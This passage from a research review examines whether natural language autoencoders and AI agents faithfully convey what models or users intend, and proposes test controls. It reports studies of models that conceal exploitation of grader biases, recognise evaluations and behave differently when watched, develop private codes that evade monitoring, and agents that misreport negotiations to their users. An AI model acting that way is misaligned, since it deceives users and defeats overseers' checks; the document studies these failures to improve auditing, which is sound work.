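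The method has nevertheless led to useful discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began. This suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. These examples are much better evidence for the description than a reconstruction score could be.

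### How a false description can find the right activation

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a description of an activation from a text about Jonn Hart. The text stated that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell.

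Both names are wrong, but the description correctly indicates that the text has just revealed somebody's real name. This may be enough to distinguish the activation from thousands of others taken from texts about subjects such as recipes or tax law. "Ellzell" might also help the reconstructor because it resembles "Grizzell".

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) apply this argument to claims about what a model is doing. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second claim is the one an overseer would care about, but the reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of those words alone. If someone replaced the second claim with one about estimating the reader's social class, the score would fall only if the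 new wording happened to move the rebuilt activation away from the original.

Denamganaï (2026) measured this effect in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. One description made nine claims about a conversation, including that it concerned trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" made one claim false and left the other eight unchanged. On average, edits of this kind moved the rebuilt activation only 0.06 degrees further from the original. Rewording a description without changing its meaning moved it 1.78 degrees further, about 30 times as much. Using a description of a different conversation moved it 23.86 degrees further.

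### Auditing the claims one by one

Denamganaï then used the reconstructor to pick the better of two descriptions. It rebuilt an activation from each and picked the description whose rebuilt activation was closer to the original. It picked the verbaliser's description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim altered, it picked the unaltered one only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, so it may have done no better than chance. A human overseer would probably do worse on the same evidence, because they could not compare a description with the activation.

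The study assumed that the verbaliser's original description was true. If the original claim was false, neither version was right, and there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour either. This could explain part of the poor result, because descriptions of this kind contain many errors.

Lek and colleagues counted such errors in four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A separate language model split each description into claims and checked them against the source text. Another judge saw only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

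| Target model | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions thus contained enough information to identify the text almost every time, even though the text did not support most of their claims. The error rates may somewhat overstate a verbaliser's mistakes, since a correct claim about what the model was planning would count as unsupported if the text did not mention the plan. Claims that the text contradicts, such as the invented names, are still errors.

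Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders and found that unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common as the reconstruction score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training on Claude models. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction makes the claims more truthful. Lek and colleagues also cite a study in which verbalisers with different starting points reached similar reconstruction scores, but some gave much less plausible descriptions.

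*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims by a released verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing each with a false alternative. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. Paraphrasing a whole description had little effect, but removing its content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the score depended on the description's general subject rather than its details.

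The 2% is a lower limit, because the test was not very sensitive. In one check, when an activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Simple classifiers also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as general topics. The verbaliser may therefore have filled in many details that were missing from the activation, much as a language model turns a weak brain signal into a complete sentence.

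Dingeto also found false claims that did matter to the reconstruction, because the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed private codes. In small artificial datasets where every correct answer was known, the verbaliser used a false phrase consistently, and the reconstructor learned what it stood for. This happened in all five standard training runs. With an independently trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to matter.

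Autoencoders in actual use show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French and shuffled their bullet points, which lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. In Denamganaï's study, a typical rewrite by an outside model did about 2% as much damage as substituting a description of another conversation.

Fraser-Taliente's team found that descriptions were more often right about a text's general theme than about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and use other methods to check anything important. But a repeated theme can still come from the verbaliser's own knowledge, because the same prior affects every description.

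### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task in their method, Flow-NLA. The reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. This lets it use information that would not improve a single best estimate made from the description alone. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but the best single estimate is still zero, the average of left and right. With a noisy copy that points somewhere between right and up, the reconstructor can use the same description to infer that the activation probably points right.

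On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims and badly written sentences. But it still rewards predicting the activation, so even a false phrase can earn a reward if it helps with the prediction.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded truth more directly. In a short final stage of training, a language model judge rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised those it could show were false. The checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, an easy way to avoid errors. The judge could check only claims about the text, which overseers can read for themselves, so it is uncertain how much the reward improves claims about the model's plans or motives.

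Dingeto's proposal, RECAP, retrains the target model and leaves the verbaliser unchanged. During training, simple classifiers read chosen facts from the target's activations, and the target learns to keep those facts easy to read. An independent classifier can then check the verbaliser's claims about them. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, this classifier scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When an adversary rewrote false descriptions to get good reconstruction scores, the classifier did so 95% of the time with RECAP and 51% without it, which is no better than guessing.

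A new verbaliser for the retrained Pythia model still stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. RECAP also requires developers to decide in advance what to check, and they are unlikely to include a secret objective. RECAP is most useful for facts that matter in every conversation, and less useful for surprises like the Russian replies.

### Testing claims about what the model is doing

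Most of these audits check a description against the text. To test a claim about the model's plans, researchers can change the corresponding activation and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's description of Claude Opus 4.6 already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They added the difference between the two to the model's activations. About half the time, this changed the planned rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house".

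An edit like this might make the model more likely to write "mouse" even if it had no plan. Another experiment avoided that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a line in the model's instructions offered a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers would earn a penalty. The resulting change in activations made odd answers much more common, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the model's choice, but point out that it could have represented the task instructions or a tendency towards certain answers rather than a belief.

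The same doubt applies to descriptions suggesting that a model knows it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente's team found such descriptions in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model itself never said anything similar. The descriptions became less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. The activations must contain something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but it might be the artificial style of the prompt rather than a belief about being tested.

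In one planted-knowledge test, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on fabricated documents about biases in the systems that grade AI answers, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor with access to the autoencoder discovered this motive without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved.

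But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the trained model, so it too had learned from the fabricated documents, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The test is like the one in which Li's target and verbaliser had both learned the fictional facts. This may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, since anything its copy learned was also in the model. It matters more for the claim that the model was using this knowledge when it added chocolate to a recipe. The researchers could test that claim by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe. If the verbaliser still mentioned biased graders, the idea would be coming from the verbaliser itself.

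Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language or a book's period from an autoencoder's descriptions than from the passage itself, for almost every phrasing of the question. This is the opposite of Li's first result. But Claude Opus 4.8 identified them much more accurately from the passage alone, so the clues were in the text. The target may have picked up on the clues without being able to report them, or the verbaliser may have inferred the language or period from what it recovered of the passage.

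Bazzani and Mossing also built a test in which they knew whether a particular cue had caused a model's mistake. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model answered that question wrongly, they removed the square and asked again. A changed answer meant that the square had misled the model. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's description whether the square had misled it.

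The verbaliser cannot copy the answer from the text, because the answer depends on what the model would have done without the square. Scores on this test improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not over the next 400, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about how a model would have answered a different prompt.

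## Which controls work for language model intermediaries

The black-square test was possible because the researchers could remove the square and ask the same model the same question again. Nobody could do this with a facilitator, who would remember the first attempt. A tester can return a language model to the same starting state, run two copies whose prompts differ by one word, and repeat each version thousands of times. The tester can also make up a new fact, which guarantees that the model has never seen it. Researchers who tested facilitated communication (FC) had to rely on screens and closed eyes, and could not fully rule out a glance.

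These advantages depend on knowing everything that goes into the prompt. A commercial assistant may add stored memories, search results or its maker's hidden instructions, and any of these could contain the answer.

A tester cannot make a model forget what it learned in training, so the model always has a prior about how people answer invitations or which flights they like. It may also infer information the tester has withheld. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, found that AI agents recommended more expensive options to users who seemed richer, even when everyone made the same request. Hiding the user's job did not solve this, because the agents could still read about the user's finances. With GPT-5.5, the gap in recommended health insurance premiums grew from $122 to $171 a month when the job was hidden.

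A test result may also stop applying overnight, for every user at once, if the provider upgrades its model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that shopping agents' choices differ between providers and shift after an upgrade.

### The controls one by one

| Control | What the tester does | How much force it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Puts a random or invented message in the person's instruction and nowhere else | Full, if nothing else hints at the message |
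| Split information | Makes the instruction and the stored context point to different answers | Full, when the instruction is clear |
| Null input | Gives the assistant the same task without the person's instruction | Full, but a blank prompt may cause odd behaviour |
| Permutation | Scores each output against another person's message | Full, if all of one person's runs stay together |
| Language model off | Compares the output with the person's bare instruction | Mostly lost |
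| Round trip | Has someone recover the message from the output | Good with human readers, weaker with the same model |
| Endorsement | Asks the person to approve the output | Weak without other checks |

Blinding had to be strict in FC so that the facilitator could get the answer only through the speller. An AI assistant receives the message as text, so it can almost certainly convey it, but its output may follow its prior rather than the message. A random message tests for this better than a secret one does. If a coin toss decides whether the person accepts or declines an invitation, the model can't predict the answer from its training. For a similar reason, the verbalisers' scores on invented people fell to zero once the foods and countries were fictional too.

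Split information is especially useful here because a tester who cannot remove the prior can still use a message that conflicts with it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) studied a milder conflict. In the study, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. For about a quarter of the new choices, a person's written instructions and past choices led the agent to different predictions. When given both, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Both kinds of information came from the person, so neither model was clearly wrong. But someone who assumed that the agent would follow written instructions over past choices would often be mistaken.

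The null-input control measures how well an agent does with no information about the person. In that condition, Claude matched 65% of people's later choices. It matched 71% with their written instructions and 74% with their 13 past choices. The instructions therefore added six points, whereas comparing 71% with a coin toss would suggest they added 21. For an assistant that writes text, the tester should replace the instruction with something like "Please reply to this" instead of leaving it blank, because a model that receives nothing may just ask what the user wants.

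Permutation is a stricter control because the agent still receives a realistic instruction. The tester scores the choices the agent made for one person against another person's answers, which shows how much of the agent's success comes from what people have in common. The tester has to shuffle people rather than individual runs, or the analysis would repeat the averaging error in the 2017 blood-flow study.

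Switching off the language model worked as a control for speech decoders because a separate network had already turned brain activity into sounds. A writing assistant produces nothing without its language model, so the closest substitute is to show recipients the user's instruction alone. If they understand "June possible, not decided" better from the tenant's note than from the finished letter, the assistant has lost part of her meaning.

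This comparison also shows whether the instruction contained the message. Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each person's preferences from the same 13 choices. An agent using that description matched 73% of the person's later choices, two percentage points more than an agent using the person's own instructions. Part of the loss therefore occurred when people tried to put their preferences into words, before the mediator did anything.

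In round-trip tests, using a reader other than the writer reduces the risk that their errors cancel out. The wrong answers should also be close to the right one, which Denamganaï recommends for testing descriptions of activations too. An email test, for example, should offer "accept" and "accept if the deadline moves", because "accept" and "complain about the parking" would be too easy to tell apart.

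People can endorse an agent independently more easily than in FC, but they are poor judges of which agent represents them better. Ellis and Huang asked participants whether an agent should use their instructions or their past choices. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not statistically different from guessing.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found something similar with real belongings. Agents bought and sold items for 69 employees in four parallel markets, only one of which counted. In two of the markets, some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38 in one market, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of these two markets and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This measures bargaining skill more than fidelity, but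 it suggests that satisfied users may not notice that a weaker agent has cost them money.

The agent may also change the standard by which the person judges it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped write a description of their views and then tested an agent based on it. Sometimes they preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. A tester who recorded only their final approval would have counted these initial disagreements as successes.

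### Whether the model knows it is a test

The facilitators knew they were being tested, but this didn't help them because they still didn't know what was in the picture. An assistant that recognises a test, however, could follow instructions more carefully than usual, which would inflate its score.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best. Because the researchers asked the question directly, the results show how well models can recognize tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

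System cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new models, give some evidence about whether models recognise tests unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* cites the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that, for recent cards, Anthropic and OpenAI typically use a second model to search the first one's written reasoning for such remarks. This search would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing Anthropic's 2026 documentation, describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

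It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, found signs that models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single request and 6% of those in which the model kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion did not appear to determine the outcome systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation where refusing might be correct, but carried out the instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which saying "this is a test" had little effect on what reasoning models did, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

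These results are mostly about safety, and an ordinary email may give a model less reason to behave differently. Even so, a tester should use real emails where possible. The tester can also mix the test emails with others from the same inbox, show them to the model in separate sessions, and ask which ones belong to a test. The tester should word this question several ways, because *EvalDetectBench* found that a question that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another.

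### Mediators with an aim of their own

A facilitator who wrote the speller's messages sincerely believed that the speller had written them. A language model can make the same kind of error without any aim of its own, by producing the most common reply when the person wanted an unusual one. An assistant can also have an aim that conflicts with the person's. It may have acquired a goal during training, or its maker may have instructed it to favour certain products, much as hidden instructions made the assistant in the co-writing experiment favour social media.

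A blinded test with a random message guards against both kinds of mediator in one respect, because a mediator cannot produce a word it has no way of knowing, whatever its aim. Most of the other controls work only if the mediator treats a test like everyday use. An assistant with an aim could convey 300 test messages perfectly and alter the one real message that mattered to that aim. It could also behave unusually when the instruction is missing, which would spoil the null-input baseline. A round trip through two copies of the same model depends on the copies not sharing a code, and endorsement depends on the mediator telling the person honestly what it has done. Testers cannot take these conditions for granted, because researchers have found models that behave differently when they appear to believe someone is watching.

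A tester who suspects a particular aim can choose messages that would help or hurt it. For example, an airline's assistant could handle 300 requests for refunds and 300 requests to book. If it weakened the refund requests more often, that might reflect the airline's interests or just how people usually write to airlines. Running the same messages through the same model without the airline's instructions would help distinguish these explanations. This would not detect an aim the model acquired in training, since both versions would share it.

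### Giving a person unusual preferences

An assistant that acts for someone may buy something, make a deal or complete a survey instead of writing a message. If the person wants what most people want, a correct choice is weak evidence that the assistant followed that person's preferences. The tester should therefore assign some users preferences that most people don't share, such as wanting a late flight or a badly reviewed kettle with a long cord. The score is how much more often the assistant picks an option when the user wants it than when the user has stated no preference.

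In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 models chose between pairs of similar products in a simulated online shop. Most had a strong default preference. A higher customer rating raised o3's chance of choosing a product by about 78 percentage points, compared with 5 for people given the same pairs. The researchers then gave six models short descriptions of the user, such as "The user doesn't put much stock in what other customers think." The models followed these descriptions even when they went against the default, but they followed them too closely, treating a mild remark almost as a rule that overrode everything else. Writing assistants similarly turned "agree" into "agree strongly". The models are now old, but the finding suggests that a test needs weak preferences as well as unusual ones.

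The preferences an agent infers can compete with those the person states. Priyanshu's team ran 325,000 trials with 13 agents and 32 invented users, all called Alex, whose finances, jobs and health differed. Each agent chose from a fixed list of 200 options. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average for rich users than for poor ones. Across the agents, rich users' flights cost $85 more than those recommended by an agent that knew nothing about the user, and poor users' flights cost $51 less.

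A rich traveller may well want a better seat, so this gap alone does not show that the agents misread anyone's wishes. The failures were clearer when the user asked for the cheapest option and some agents still took wealth into account. In one example, the user wanted the most affordable flight to Chicago, and the agent recommended a $601 business-class ticket when a $91 ticket was on the list.

Agents that answer surveys do worse against a null baseline. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict 164 further responses across 19 new studies. They scored its accuracy by how close it came to the person's real answer, with 1 as a perfect match:

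| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The model achieved about 88% of its improvement over random answers without any information about the person. The higher correlation in the first row shows that it picked up some individual differences, though not many. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) also found that personas without any features produced preferences remarkably similar to those of detailed personas. A harder test would score only questions on which a person's answer was far from the average.

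An agent can have a high match rate and still misrepresent someone's taste. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared the films, books and podcasts that 348 people chose with those an agent chose for them. An agent that knew nothing about the person picked much more popular items than the person had. An agent given a summary of the person's ChatGPT history picked less popular items than the person had, but from a narrower range. An agent that always picks the option someone is most likely to choose could match her more often than any other agent, yet never pick the unusual film she would choose once a month. Testers should therefore compare the whole set of choices as well as each individual choice.

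Negotiation adds a second place where meaning can be lost, because the agent speaks both to the other side and to its own user. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, such as dividing $100 or selling a used car. In some negotiations, the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, a simulated user could talk to the agent and had to approve the deal, but could not see what the two agents told each other.

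With a user present, agents presented a flexible preference as fixed in 17% of runs, up from 3%. One user described a price as a strong target, not a minimum, and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents also misreported the negotiation to their own user in 13% of runs, for example by claiming that a seller had refused to go lower when the seller never said so. That rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If an agent gives its user a false account of the alternatives, the user's approval of a deal is weak evidence of what they want, just as a speller's "yes" is weak evidence when it comes through the facilitator.

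Agents that misreported did not get better deals, so the misreports seem more likely to be careless than strategic. The users were simulated and another model judged the conversations, so the rates may differ with real people.

Parties with a user present earned 13.7% more on average in these games. A tester who looked only at earnings would have concluded that talking to the user made the agents better representatives, and would have missed the misreporting. Earnings also depend on the opponent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses an opponent that follows fixed rules, so every agent faces the same conditions. *Agentic Interactions*, an experiment in which people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, found that results varied systematically with the writer. This is good evidence that agents convey something about their principals, though not necessarily what the principals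 wanted.

### A test for an email assistant

Suppose a freelance illustrator wants to know whether an assistant can answer her email. She could test it as follows:

1. She takes 300 real emails from different conversations and writes down four possible answers to each. For a job due in March, they might be to accept, to accept only if the deadline moves to April, to decline without giving a reason, or to ask for the manuscript before deciding. A program picks one at random and records it.
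2. She writes an instruction for that answer in her usual style. A friend who has not seen the record reads the instruction and says which answer it expresses.
3. The assistant drafts each reply in a new session, with its normal access to her inbox but no ability to send anything.
4. The assistant drafts a second set of replies with her instruction replaced by "Please reply to this".
5. People who have not seen the instructions read each email and its reply, and choose which of the four answers it gives, or "none of these". The pile also contains 50 replies that she wrote herself.
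6. The readers list every promise, date and reason in the reply, and she marks any that she did not supply.

She records the answers before she sees any drafts so that the assistant cannot influence them. The random choice also makes scoring much easier. If she usually accepts 80% of the jobs she is offered, an assistant that always accepted would be right 80% of the time without reading her instructions. With four equally likely answers, an assistant that ignored her instructions would match the recorded answer at most 25% of the time on average.

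The replies written without her instruction show what the assistant does by default. If its mistakes in the main test usually match those defaults, it is probably replacing her message with its prior. If the mistakes are mostly small changes to the right answer, such as dropping a condition, it is distorting her message.

The unlikely answers matter because models often fail to follow instructions that go against their training habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) found this with requests such as avoiding bullet points. An assistant may struggle to decline a well-paid job without apologising or inventing an excuse. The mild and conditional answers matter too, because eight of the nine models that Liu and colleagues tested did worst on either a plain "agree" or a plain "disagree", without "strongly".

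The friend's reading shows whether the instruction was unclear or the reply was bad. The 50 replies she wrote herself show how often readers misunderstand her without an assistant. The list of promises catches errors that the four options would miss, such as a reply that correctly accepts the job but also offers free revisions.

Because the program chose the answers, she will sometimes ask for things she does not want. She should therefore also test a smaller set of emails with her real intentions, again recorded first. For that set, the replies written without her instruction are the baseline. If she then reads the drafts and says what she now wants, the tester can see whether reading them changed her mind, as long as there is a comparison group of emails she answered unaided.

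### What 300 trials can establish

If the assistant makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, for cases like those tested. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.049, and at any higher rate it is smaller. No failures in n trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and a tester who expects one failure needs 473 trials to get the limit below 1%.

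Relying on readers can make the failure count too high or too low. Some readers will misread a good reply, so a third person should compare each apparent mistake with the recorded answer. A reply that ignored the instruction could also match the recorded answer by luck one time in four, so no failures in 300 trials would put the rate of such replies below about 1.3% rather than 1%.

The trials must also be independent. A model that handles an email well once will probably do so again, so running 30 emails ten times each would be much quicker but less informative than running 300 different emails. If results for the same email had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 repeated runs would be equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and a perfect score would only show that the failure rate is below about 5%.

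The limit applies to the whole mixture of cases. If only 30 of the 300 recorded answers were unusual, a perfect score on those 30 would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10% when she wants something unusual. If she is worried about those messages, she needs 300 of them to get the same limit.

Whenever the assistant is updated, she has to test it again, with some new emails added. Having people read all the new replies takes much more work than generating them, so she could have a different model compare the old and new replies to each email. Her readers would then get the replies whose meaning seems to have changed, along with a random sample of the rest in case the model misses a change.
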